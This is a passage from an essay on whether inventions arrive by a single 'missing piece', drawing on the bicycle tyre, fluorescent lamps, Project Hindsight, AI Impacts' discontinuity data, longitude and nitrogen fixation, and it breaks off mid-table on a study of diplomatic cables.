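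In a simplified history, the Ordinary leads to Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which had a lower front wheel and a chain driving the back one, and from there to the modern bicycle. A chain lets the wheel turn more than once for each turn of the pedals, so a 28-inch wheel geared two to one goes as far per pedal turn as a 56-inch wheel driven directly, and the rider sits much nearer the ground. In hindsight, the chain looks like a strong candidate for the missing piece. But the Bicyclette failed commercially, while makers sold some of the "safety ordinaries", modified high-wheelers that appear in the simplified history as amusing mistakes.

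Pinch and Bijker date the invention of the safety bicycle to the period from 1879 to 1898 rather than to a single event in 1884. They call the process by which a design becomes settled "stabilisation", and suggest measuring it by how much detail a speaker has to give when describing the design. By 1898 a speaker could just say "safety bicycle" to mean one with low wheels, a chain to the back wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. They admit that the measure is rough, because patents include details that handbooks leave out.

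### The air tyre

The last item on that list has its own missing-piece story. By 1900 *Wheeling* magazine was calling John Dunlop "the inventor of the air-tyre", in a passage that Online Bicycle Museum's *The Pneumatic Tyre* reprints. In 1956 a writer in Motor Sport's *Enthusiasts' Directory* called the tyre's introduction one of the greatest individual advances in transport. But Pinch and Bijker found little early agreement about what the tyre was good for:

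| Group | Problem that mattered to them | First view of the air tyre |
|---|---|---|
| Dunlop and other supporters | Vibration on small wheels | A cure for it |
| Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers | Speed | A cure for a problem they did not have |
| Most engineers | Side-slipping | Likely to make it worse |
| The general public | Appearance | Ugly and comical |

A reviewer at the Stanley Exhibition, an annual cycle show, had not tried the tyres himself. He had heard that they gave a luxurious ride but slipped on muddy roads. He expected trouble keeping them inflated, and thought their looks alone would keep them out of general use.

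Somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle, and spectators laughed at it until it outpaced every rival. Officials soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable start in races against low bicycles with air tyres, and before long no serious racer rode anything else.

Closure occurs when the groups concerned stop disputing what a device is and one design becomes standard. Pinch and Bijker classify the racing episode as closure by redefining the problem. Sporting cyclists and the public accepted the tyre because it had become a way to go as fast as possible. They never came to agree that vibration, the problem it was first meant to solve, needed a cure.

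Closure can also be rhetorical, when people persuade a group that a problem is solved whether or not it is. Pinch and Bijker's example is an advertisement that promised "almost absolute safety" on the Facile bicycle, although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were still dangerous. It is not a very good example, because the advertisement opened with the question of why cyclists risked life and limb on high machines, and so relied on the safety dispute to sell a lower one. Pinch and Bijker describe the advertisement only as an attempt at closure.

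The tyre also came in more than one design, though the story treats it as a single component. Dunlop's first version was a simple tube glued to the rim. Charles Welch patented a detachable tyre in 1890, and Online Bicycle Museum's *Pneumatic Tyre Patents* reports that Dunlop promptly bought the rights. According to the cycling historian Paul Rubenson, American cyclists mostly used a "single-tube" tyre for forty years. Its casing and inner tube were bonded together, and it was almost unknown outside the United States.

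This history only partly supports the foresight claim. Nearly every maker of low bicycles at the exhibition showed some device against vibration, usually springs, and spring frames were still on sale in 1896. An expert could therefore have said, correctly, that the low bicycle needed something to stop the shaking. But that expert would have had little reason to predict that the cure would win over racing cyclists, who did not want one. What counts as missing depends on which problem a group is trying to solve, and here the decisive problem changed after the component had arrived.

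### A lamp that changed its purpose while on sale

Many small rival companies made bicycles. Bijker later studied the fluorescent lamp, in a market with a few very powerful companies, for a chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law, 1992). General Electric and Westinghouse released the lamp in the United States on 21 April 1938, and Bijker again found that people settled what the product was after its launch.

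General Electric sold the fluorescent lamp for coloured lighting, where it was thirty to forty times as efficient as ordinary bulbs. The New York World's Fair of 1939 had an elaborate colour scheme that the lighting engineers wanted to maintain after dark. A General Electric director admitted that the organisers of two forthcoming fairs would have used rival tubes if the company had not supplied a lamp.

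Within six months, the lamp companies were also advertising fluorescent tubes as highly efficient daylight for indoor use. This alarmed the electricity companies, which had long promoted General Electric's and Westinghouse's bulbs in return for help in selling more power. An internal Westinghouse memorandum explains why. Its author compared the profits from fluorescent and ordinary lighting at equal cost to the customer, and found that fluorescent lighting was worth six times as much to lamp makers but only half as much to electricity companies. (Bijker notes that the figures chosen were unfavourable to fluorescent lighting.)

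The electricity companies argued that the tubes were useful for coloured light and little else. The lamp makers might have given way, but a smaller firm, Hygrade Sylvania, began selling its own fluorescent lamps in 1939. It soon had 20% of the fluorescent market, compared with about 5.5% of the market for ordinary bulbs. The two sides ended the dispute with a third version, the high-intensity daylight lamp, named for its brightness rather than its economy.

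Standard histories trace fluorescent lighting from a gas-filled tube of 1860 through a series of improvements towards white indoor light. The coloured lamp of 1938 looks out of place in that sequence. Bijker treats the coloured lamp and the two daylight lamps as three different artefacts, which seems exaggerated, since the early range also included daylight tubes. Memoranda and speeches from the time are good evidence for the more modest claim that the companies began selling the lamp before they had agreed what it was for, and that commercial interests did as much as any technical gap to decide its use.

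The size of the jump also depends on the purpose chosen. One advertisement claimed "three to two hundred times as much light for the same wattage". The electricity companies pointed out that the highest figures held only for colours such as green and blue. A historian who measured coloured light would report a far larger jump than one who measured white light, even for the same family of lamps.

### Errors, missing groups and consequences

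The cycling historian Nick Clayton accused Pinch and Bijker of getting the bicycle's history wrong, and they defended their approach in a 2002 reply. How much any errors matter depends on how the case is used. In 1984 Pinch and Bijker called their model "primarily heuristic", a way of finding aspects of a history that deserve attention, and such a model can still be useful if a date is wrong. But the bicycle is also their main evidence that a component can succeed for a reason its inventor did not intend, and that claim depends on an accurate history.

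The 1984 account has gaps even on its own terms. To show that engineers disagreed about the tyre, Pinch and Bijker imagine interviewing them in 1890, then quote sources such as the exhibition reviewer. They also leave out how the engineers came to accept the tyre, calling this "another story". That explanation would have been the most useful part, because the engineers objected to side-slipping and leaks. If makers fixed those faults, the tyre's success would owe more to ordinary technical improvement than the racing episode suggests.

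Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object to how the theory deals with power. Bijker recommends finding the relevant groups by the snowball method, which means asking a few participants to name others, then asking those people the same question. This may miss people whom the participants had shut out, and it doesn't guarantee a complete list. The 1984 history of the bicycle concentrates on types of rider, while Bijker's 1995 version gives manufacturers a larger part and adds Parliament and advertising. Klein and Kleinman ask, "is a bigger snowball a better snowball?" The lighting study has a similar gap, since Bijker says customers have no direct voice in it.

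Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, adds that women and elderly men made up over half of the adult population, but that Pinch and Bijker do not say how many of them cycled or what class they came from. Pinch and Bijker therefore wrongly treat these groups as equal in influence to rich young men.

Stewart Russell had already made this criticism of Pinch and Bijker. In their reply, *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*, they said they had "no serious quarrel with his general approach". Bijker's 1995 book added the "technological frame", the shared goals, theories, tests and rules of thumb that guide what a group tries. Klein and Kleinman consider this a useful first step but find that it still doesn't explain why one group's view prevails over another's.

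This is the most damaging objection for anyone who wants to use the theory against missing-piece stories. If the theory can't predict which group's problem will win, a historian who knows that the air tyre succeeded can always look back for a group that accepted it and call that closure. The explanation is then as vulnerable to hindsight bias as the story it replaces.

The political theorist Langdon Winner complained that these sociologists study how a technology comes about but neglect its effects on people, and that they avoid taking any moral position. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, replies that most of Winner's criticisms concern the narrowness of the theory's aims, not its reasoning. That seems right, since the social effects of cycling have no bearing on whether the air tyre was a missing piece. But Winner also suspected that technical change has causes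 beyond the actions of the groups involved, possibly including properties of the technology itself, and Brey considers this a real challenge to the method.

### Can a part simply be better?

Brey distinguishes strong and mild versions of the theory. Strong constructivists, among whom he counts Pinch and Bijker, refuse to explain a device's success by its actual properties. Mild constructivists allow for real properties and effects but usually define them relative to a social setting.

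The strong version cannot easily explain what happened on the race track. By Pinch and Bijker's own account, "the high speed achieved" silenced the crowd, and no advertisement could have produced that speed with solid tyres. The head starts are even better evidence, because officials who had to make races fair were estimating a physical difference before anyone was writing a history of the tyre. Pinch and Bijker answer that speed on a track need not be the most important quality of a bicycle, and may not match speed on a road. This is a good reason to doubt that speed explains everyone's acceptance of the tyre, though it doesn't cast doubt on the speed measured at the track.

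Mountain bikes show how a physical effect and a group's purpose together shape a design. In the 1970s, a few riders in Marin County, California, rebuilt old Schwinn children's bikes to race down a mountain. The tube under the saddle leaned back at 70°, compared with 73° or 74° on a typical racing bike, and the wheels were further apart. Rosen explains that this put the rider's weight towards the back, so the bike was stable downhill, but its front wheel tended to lift uphill. Riders in the logging country of the American Northwest needed to climb and steer over small logs, so designers made them steeper frames. The frame's effect on the rider's weight was a physical fact, but whether it needed correcting depended on where people rode.

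The mountain bike also reopened a design that had seemed finished for most of a century. In *Rethinking Bicycle Histories*, Cox (2018) notes the irony that Pinch and Bijker set out to overturn tidy histories of heroic inventors, but popular writers took "stabilisation" to mean that the bicycle's meaningful development was over.

The rule that historians should explain winners and losers in the same way therefore suits the foresight claim, which they have to assess without regard to the outcome. The rule is less suited to explaining why the tyre succeeded, because it would hide the tyre's speed, which was one of the causes. A component can bring a large, measurable gain and still not be "the" missing piece until people agree on what to measure. People also have to choose what counts as success in AI.

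## How many contributions appear when an invention is traced backwards?

Military equipment is a convenient place to count the contributions behind an improvement, because a navy that replaces one sea mine with another mostly wants both to do the same job, whereas cyclists disagreed about what a bicycle was for. In July 1965 the US Department of Defense ordered such a count, because officials wanted to know what they had got for about $10 billion of spending on science and technology since the Second World War. *Project Hindsight* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, reports the results.

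### From the finished weapon to the first idea

Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers studied 20 recent weapons and other equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer, a radar and a transport aircraft. Where they could, they compared each one with an older system that did roughly the same job. They searched the newer system's parts and materials for science or technology that the older one had not used. When they found some, they asked the people who had used it where it came from. They then traced that source, whether a document or a person, in the same way until they reached whoever had the idea first.

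The teams counted "research or exploratory development events", each a fairly short period of work in which somebody had a new idea and showed that it was feasible. One component might depend on a single event or on a long chain of them. By the end, the teams had described 710 events.

The simplest weapon, the M-102 howitzer, drew on five to seven events. It was light enough for a helicopter to carry and fired about 40% further than its predecessor. Much of the improvement came from a better steel, which saved weight and withstood higher pressure. Other events improved aluminium welding, propellant manufacture and the control of barrel wear. The change from the Minuteman I intercontinental missile to Minuteman II drew on about 50 events, and the Mark 56 sea mine drew on more than 100.

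In *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 summary in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson attributed the newer system's gains in performance and cost over the older one largely to the combined effect of many innovations. Only 10% of these innovations existed when engineers designed the older system.

If the old mine had lacked a single part, most of the ingredients of the new one should have been available at the time, but nine out of ten were not. This counts against the idea that the older designers had nearly everything they needed, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The teams left out everything that the old and new systems had in common, and they rarely looked for technology from before 1945. Both choices remove old contributions from the count. The figure also describes the state of knowledge when the older system was designed, often ten years or more before the new one. Ninety-nine innovations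 could have arrived steadily in the meantime, leaving only the hundredth missing.

### Three months per system

The project's staff acknowledged that the lists were incomplete. Each team had about three months. The team that studied the mines thought it had examined over 95% of the relevant events, while the C-141 transport aircraft team put its share at 20%. The staff estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many events, which implies a total of roughly 1,400 to 2,100.

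Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately to check whether the choice of investigators mattered. One examined almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's. If both lists had been random samples of all the events, the longer one would have contained about 90% of them. The staff estimated that it contained less than 70%. Both teams probably found the same well-documented events and missed the same obscure ones, so their agreement is not good evidence that either list was complete.

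Some contributors were also easier to find than others. The Minuteman II team noticed that companies were usually happy to send reports on their contributions, because they had a profit motive. Government laboratories often had no records of the work and no staff who remembered it.

### Does the transistor count once?

In a pilot study for the project, *Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development* (1965), Bastress, Bovarnick and colleagues looked at several hundred ideas behind six weapons and thought only two were breakthroughs. These were the transistor and a high-temperature shock tube, a laboratory device for studying very hot gases. Many people in the 1960s believed that new weapons depended on a series of breakthroughs.

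They found that most of the other ideas were modest and depended on one another. For example, the Mark 46 torpedo's guidance system could search quickly, but this was useful only because the torpedo was fast. Its speed came from several innovations in the fuel and motor, which required a better propeller, less noise from the flow of water, and better processing of the sonar signal.

The main objection to the project is that it counted all events equally. Its list of 710 events has one entry for the transistor and one for a method of welding aluminium. A count doesn't show that transistors changed what computers could do, and therefore what weapons could do. Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the National Science Foundation, was among the critics of this equal counting.

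The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering used the transistor to argue that all the events used in a single weapon have essentially equal value and should be weighted equally. Transistors would be of little value, it reasoned, in a missile's guidance computer that had large, leaky capacitors, coils on huge iron cores, lead batteries and a chassis of weak steel.

This argument shows only that all the parts were necessary, not that they were equally hard to invent or replace. Equal credit is also compatible with a sudden jump, as with the imaginary five-part machine. Elsewhere the officials describe a weapon as a blend of 100, 200 or 300 advances, each fairly insignificant alone. That would fit gradual progress much better, but it is a different claim from the one about the capacitors.

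Project Hindsight singled out four groups of scientific work as especially important because so many weapon systems relied on them: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistors together with the miniature components used alongside them.

### Looking back further

The teams classified 91% of the events as technology and only 9% as science. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. That study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), covered civilian innovations such as the contraceptive pill, the videotape recorder and the electron microscope.

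Its researchers went back as far as the 1850s. They traced magnetic ferrites, which early computers used for memory, from crystal chemistry in 1895 through work on telecommunications, ceramics and magnetism to the first commercial use in the 1950s. They classified about 70% of all the events they traced as research done without an application in mind. Such research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so a study that traced events back only to 1945 would have missed much of it.

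The two studies do not contradict each other as much as the percentages suggest. They used different definitions of science, and one followed upgrades to existing weapons while the other followed new inventions up to their first use. Bastress and colleagues had also noticed that innovators usually had no idea which pieces of basic research they were drawing on, because the knowledge had long since passed into textbooks. An investigator who keeps asking people for their sources will tend to stop at the textbook. (Each result also suited its sponsor. The Defense Department learned that it had directly funded 85% of the events, and the Science Foundation learned that undirected research was the basis of everything else.)

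The Army returned to the method in 2004 with a series of studies called Project Hindsight Revisited. *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006) reports 134 critical events behind the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, including 55 for the tank. Its definition was broader than the original project's and included management decisions, such as the choice of a gas turbine over a diesel engine for the tank.

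Lyons and colleagues counted only contributions that improved on the previous system. Otherwise, they explain, they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory in the early twentieth century and found critical events "all along the way". Their count of 55 therefore depends on where they decided to stop.

### The hunt for precursors

A defender of missing-piece stories can reply to critics that if the count of contributions keeps growing as researchers look further back, they will find many contributors behind any invention, even one that arrived suddenly. Hindsight might then shape the gradual history as much as the heroic one.

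In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticised writers who treated English history as a steady advance towards the liberties of their own day. These writers divided people in the past into those who had helped and those who had stood in the way, and the result, Butterfield wrote, was "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". Whig histories have many heroes, but progress in them is gradual because each hero carries the same cause a little further. Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts mattered when they knew how a war had ended, and Butterfield's historians also used the ending to decide which people belonged in the story.

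Historians of science found the same mistake in the search for precursors. Alexandre Koyré remarked that nobody has ever thought of themselves as somebody else's precursor, and that seeing them as one is a good way to misunderstand them. In the 1960s Georges Canguilhem denied that Aristarchus, the Greek astronomer who proposed in the third century BC that the earth moves round the sun, was a precursor of Copernicus. Copernicus had built a complete system of astronomy, in which moving the centre changed the size of the universe and the meaning of up and down, so the two could make the same claim while working on different problems.

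The Hindsight teams had some protection against this mistake because they followed a chain of use. Somebody had to say where an idea had come from, and a similarity to an earlier idea was not enough. Under this rule, the barbed fence that Morley showed at an Iowa fair would count towards Glidden's only if Glidden, or somebody he learned from, had known about it. The protection was imperfect because it relied on what people remembered years later, and the teams accepted claims to an invention without requiring a patent or other document. TRACES had less protection because some of the steps it linked were many years apart.

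Neither method deals with dead ends. The Navaho missile never entered service, but when the teams traced the guidance systems and rocket engines of later missiles, they repeatedly found work that engineers had done for it. A history that presents the Navaho as a step toward Minuteman is right that Minuteman drew on this work, but misleading about the engineers' aim, which was to build the Navaho.

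The Hindsight teams did not study failures, partly because they found them hard to define. Bastress and colleagues traced some ideas forwards as well as backwards, which should help reveal failures, but they kept only the ideas that had ended up in a weapon. So nobody knows how many equally promising small advances from the same years failed, or whether large breakthroughs failed less often.

### A hundred events and one jump

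Suppose a new missile is ten times as effective as the old one, and a team traces the improvement to 100 events. If each event improved the missile by the same proportion, each added about 2.3%. But one event could have made it five times as effective while the other 99 together doubled its effectiveness, at about 0.7% each. The team would count 100 events in both cases.

Even 100 equal gains may reach the user all at once, because armed forces replace whole systems. The US Navy would have needed at least 40 of its wartime SP radars to match one AN/SPS-48 from the 1960s. A sailor who had used only those two models would have seen a fortyfold leap, although the Navy had other radars in between, so the real steps were smaller. But a single important invention can produce a smooth trend if manufacturers take years to make it cheap and reliable.

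The dates of the events are more useful than their number. In the purest missing-piece story, all but one of the machine's parts are finished. About 41% of the events for the Lance missile, and about 60% of those for Minuteman II, happened after development had begun. Engineers were still working out many parts of these missiles at once, so neither was missing only one piece.

The dates also give mixed evidence about foresight. In over 85% of the technological events, a group that needed the result had defined the problem before anyone solved it. This supports the view that engineers can identify what is missing, although people asked about it years later may have remembered the work as more purposeful than it was. Engineers were much worse at judging a whole project. The Defense Department started developing the Bullpup missile, the C-141 and Lance after assurances that the necessary knowledge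 already existed, but the dates show that it did not. The officials' explanation was that designers extrapolate from experience and have to extrapolate further for more advanced systems.

All of this evidence comes from a sample that favours gradual progress. The project's staff preferred systems with comparable predecessors, so they mostly studied better versions of things that already worked. The Wrights' aeroplane had no working predecessor to compare it with. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering accepted that its main finding would probably not hold for the first atomic bomb. It thought the bomb could be explained by a small number of very significant events involving Einstein, Fermi and a few other physicists. That was an impression, since no team traced the bomb. A study starting from the discovery of radioactivity in the 1890s would presumably have found a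 long list of contributors too, but nobody could have worked out from the list's length how much more powerful the bomb was than earlier explosives.

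## Which missing-piece stories survive a check against records made beforehand?

Measurements made, prizes offered and warnings printed before an invention can't have been influenced by its success. If missing-piece stories were only a product of hindsight, they should do badly when checked against such records. The atomic bomb, which the Defense Department's officials set aside as a probable exception, is some of the best evidence for the missing-piece view. AI Impacts estimated that it was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in earlier explosives.

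### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts collected inventions that people thought had caused abrupt progress, chose something measurable about each one, and looked for data from before and after. By 2020 it had examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. It found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, produced by 63 events. Grace judged 48 of those events not robust, because the earlier trends were too unclear. Five events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. These ten caused robust jumps of more than a hundred:

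| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | What seems to lie behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | A decision to build a huge ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A much faster cable |
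| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Demand for a weapon to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military load | 351 | Aircraft range passed a threshold |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 | A new source of energy and enormous spending |
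| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military load | About 500 | Rocket range passed a threshold |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of material |

A rough calculation is enough to check the figure for nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as effective as the same weight of TNT to twice as effective, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. That is another eleven doublings, or more than 5,000 years of progress at the old rate, and the jump would remain under any plausible choice of trend.

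Its cause is less clear. Grace lists four unusual features of the bomb. It used a kind of energy that physicists had only just learned to release, and they did not realise a bomb was possible until it was already worth attempting on a huge scale. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. And a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, so engineers could not start with a small bomb and gradually build larger ones. Only the first feature looks much like a missing piece. AI Impacts also found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on cost was weak.

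Several of the other jumps had no late component. The *Great Eastern* was a much larger version of a known kind of ship, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to.

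The 1919 flight was not possible until planes had enough range, and by then they had also become faster, which made the jump in crossing speed much bigger. The Wrights' 1903 machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships.

The missile is a similar case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cover the shortest Atlantic crossing. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to far exceed the speed record, which then stood at a few hundred knots. But Grace points out that someone who had watched rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted this jump by extending the two trends, without thinking that rockets lacked any particular part.

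The first transatlantic cable comes closest to satisfying all three claims in a missing-piece story. Telegraphs already worked on land, and the missing link was obvious enough for Cyrus Field to raise money for a cable and lead five attempts to lay it. When the 1858 attempt succeeded, the time to send a short message fell from over a week to hours. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed after about a month, and replacing it took eight years, mostly because the project lacked support. Field's persistence may have brought the second cable forward by years, which is a reasonable basis for credit, but it had little to do with how much either cable sped up communication.

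### The inventions that did not jump

Some of the most famous inventions did much worse. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which removed seeds from cotton, came out 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend in pounds cleaned per person per day, but the trend was too noisy for Grace to call this robust. Two obscure improvements, in 1747 and 1788, look far larger in the same unreliable data. American cotton production was growing just as fast before Whitney. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, partly because doctors already had an effective though unpleasant drug. The printing press changed the growth rate of book production more clearly than its level, cutting the doubling time from 104 years to 43.

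AI Impacts also found no jump in the Wrights' first flight. In aircraft speed records from 1903 to 1976, the only jump of more than ten years' progress came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2 jet set a record 19 years ahead of the earlier trend. The best-known missing-piece story therefore lacks the measured jump that the fission bomb, also on Yudkowsky's list, has. This doesn't prove that control was unimportant in 1903.

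Changes of pace like that of the printing press are common in the data. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in the rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. A new component may therefore matter mainly because it allows later improvements to come faster. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the new materials and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

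### How the choice of measures affects the count

Almost a third of the trends (32%) contained at least one large, robust discontinuity, but the trends are not typical because the collection is skewed towards jumps. AI Impacts offered a bounty of between $50 and $500 for a strong example, according to the magazine Discover. Even in this collection, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, though they accounted for 14% of all the progress.

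The count of 88 discontinuities greatly overstates the support for missing-piece stories, which are usually about whether something does its job. Of the 88, 73 were in the 16 measures, out of 38, that AI Impacts calls product features. These are qualities that are good to have but aren't the main purpose, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship. Only two were in the six measures that came closer to how well a product did its job, such as cotton cleaned per person per day.

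The data come from before each event, but the researchers who drew the trends knew what happened next. Grace expects many small errors in the data, but would be surprised if correcting them changed more than three of the ten entries on the list. The exercise also convinced Grace that large jumps are more common than Grace had thought, which is unwelcome for critics of missing-piece stories. The earlier searches had been poor at finding such jumps.

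### Longitude: a prize for the missing piece

Trends show whether performance jumped, but not whether anybody knew what was missing. A prize is better evidence of what people knew, because its sponsors have to describe what they want before they have it.

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Sailors could get their latitude from the height of the sun or a star, but had no reliable way to tell how far east or west they were. The full reward required an error of no more than half a degree after a voyage to the West Indies. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows the local time and the time at home can convert the difference into longitude:

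longitude difference in degrees = 15 × time difference in hours

Half a degree of longitude corresponds to two minutes of time, so a clock that gained or lost a steady three seconds a day would just miss the target on a six-week voyage.

In 1530 Gemma Frisius, a Flemish astronomer, proposed carrying a clock to sea to find longitude. In 1714 Isaac Newton told a parliamentary committee that an exact watch would work, but that a ship's motion and changes in heat, damp and gravity had so far prevented anyone from making one. He also listed rival methods, including one that used the moon as a clock, since it moves steadily past the stars. But astronomers' theory of the moon's motion was only good enough to fix a ship's longitude within two or three degrees.

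In the popular version, best known from Dava Sobel's *Longitude* (1995), the lone clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem of finding longitude at sea while hostile astronomers obstructed him. Harrison did build a watch accurate enough for the task. He worked for about thirty years on three large timekeepers and then a watch about 13 centimetres across, now called H4. On a trial voyage to Barbados in 1764, H4 was wrong by about 39 seconds after 47 days, which is equivalent to less than ten nautical miles, a third of the permitted error.

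Historians such as Richard Dunn and Rebekah Higgitt, in *Finding Longitude* (2014), discuss Harrison alongside the other people working on the problem, including the officials who had funded him since 1737. The moon method also became practical in the 1760s. It required an instrument that could measure angles from a moving deck, which John Hadley had described in 1731, and better tables of the moon's motion, which the German astronomer Tobias Mayer supplied. From 1767 the *Nautical Almanac*, under the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, printed the angles between the moon and certain stars in advance, saving navigators hours of calculation. The method was less precise than a good watch, because an error of one-sixtieth of a degree in the angle put the longitude out by nearly half a degree. But it worked on any clear night when the moon was in a suitable position, and navigators could use it to check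 whether a watch had gone wrong.

H4 was also very hard to copy. Larcum Kendall made a duplicate that James Cook took on his second voyage and praised, but it cost several hundred pounds. John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw later made chronometers affordable with a different, simpler mechanism. The Royal Navy did not routinely issue chronometers to its ships until about 1825, and the *Nautical Almanac* printed its lunar tables until 1906.

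The foresight claim survives very well. Half a century before Harrison succeeded, experts had proposed a watch, stated the accuracy it needed and identified the main obstacles to making it. They could not tell whether watches or lunar observations would prove the better method, and navigators used both for several decades. The best result on a trial voyage did jump, but navigation on ordinary ships improved over two generations as the price of chronometers fell, a delay that could not have been predicted from H4's trial alone.

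### Nitrogen: a correct warning and the wrong remedy

In September 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that wheat-eating nations would run short of bread by the 1930s. Crops need nitrogen, and air is mostly nitrogen, but plants can use it only after bacteria, lightning or chemists have "fixed" it, meaning combined it with other elements. Farmers fertilized their fields with sodium nitrate from Chile, and Crookes expected the supply to run out within decades. He called the fixing of nitrogen from the air one of the "great discoveries awaiting the ingenuity of chemists".

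Crookes's remedy was to make nitrate with an electric arc, which burns nitrogen in air. He reckoned that cheap power from Niagara could produce it for less than the Chilean price. Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde opened an arc plant in Norway in 1905, but the process used so much electricity that it was economical only near cheap waterpower, and another process eventually replaced it.

The winning process combines nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia:

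N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means that ammonia also breaks down again. Forming ammonia turns four molecules of gas into two, so high pressure favours it. The reaction also gives off heat, so low temperature favours ammonia too, but makes the reaction too slow to be useful. A catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, lets the reaction run at a temperature where a useful amount of ammonia remains.

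Skilled people had tried and failed to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. Wilhelm Ostwald thought he had succeeded in 1900, until Carl Bosch, a young chemist at the German company BASF, found that the ammonia came from nitrogen already in the iron catalyst. Fritz Haber first measured the reaction at ordinary pressure and about 1,000°C, where roughly one part in ten thousand turned into ammonia, and considered it commercially unpromising. With the engineer Robert Le Rossignol, he then raised the pressure to nearly 200 atmospheres. In July 1909 they showed BASF's chemists an apparatus that produced about 125 millilitres of liquid ammonia an hour.

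Haber's best catalyst was osmium, a metal so rare that BASF could buy up most of the world's stock and still not have enough for an industry. By 1912, Alwin Mittasch's group at BASF had tested some 2,500 substances in about 6,500 trials. One early success came from a Swedish iron ore, whose impurities made it work far better than pure iron. The group used this finding to develop a cheap catalyst of iron with small additions of other oxides. A history that stopped at Haber's work could call either high pressure or the catalyst the missing piece, but it would leave out this search.

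Bosch, meanwhile, had to build the reactor. The first steel tubes burst after a few days because hot hydrogen at high pressure entered the metal and removed the carbon that made it strong. Bosch lined a steel shell with soft iron, which had little carbon to lose, and drilled small holes in the shell to let leaking hydrogen escape. BASF also needed huge amounts of pure hydrogen and compressors that could run continuously.

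Its plant at Oppau opened in 1913 and was making about 20 tonnes a day in 1914. That was some ten thousand times the output of Haber's laboratory apparatus, but it supplied less than 2% as much nitrogen as Chile exported. The First World War then cut Germany off from Chile, and the German government paid for a rapid expansion because explosives, like fertiliser, need fixed nitrogen. Chilean nitrate remained an important export in the 1920s, and most of the growth in synthetic fertiliser came after 1945.

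Crookes correctly identified the gap eleven years before Haber's demonstration, but backed the wrong solution. Filling the gap took high pressure, the catalyst and the lined reactor together, and the catalyst and reactor became urgent only after Haber had shown that the reaction could work. Electricity supply developed in a similar way, with the solution to one problem exposing the next. A forecaster in 1898 could have said with some confidence that fixed nitrogen would transform farming, but would have had no basis for predicting that the timing would depend on a lined steel tube.

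### Judging importance at the time

Writers remember longitude and nitrogen because people named these problems and then solved them. A fair test of foresight would start with everything that people considered important at the time, including what later came to nothing. Nobody seems to have assembled such a record for technology, but Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, found something close to it for diplomacy.

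Risi and colleagues wanted to test an argument by the philosopher Arthur Danto. Danto argued that even an ideal chronicler, who knows everything that has happened up to the present, could not say which events were historic, because their significance depends on what happens later. Risi and colleagues used 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department sent or received between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, official historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for a published record of American foreign policy.

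The researchers scored how important each cable had seemed at the time, using 22 details such as its secrecy, its urgency and whether it was meant for the president or secretary of state. In the full collection, the highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to be chosen than the lowest. Although that gap is small, a chance of about 4% is more than forty times the average cable's chance of 0.09%.

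The team also trained a machine-learning model to act as Danto's chronicler. They trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their text and which ones the historians had chosen, and then tested whether it could identify the 168 chosen cables among about 320,000 from 1979.

| Method | Cables it selected | Correct | Chosen cables it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
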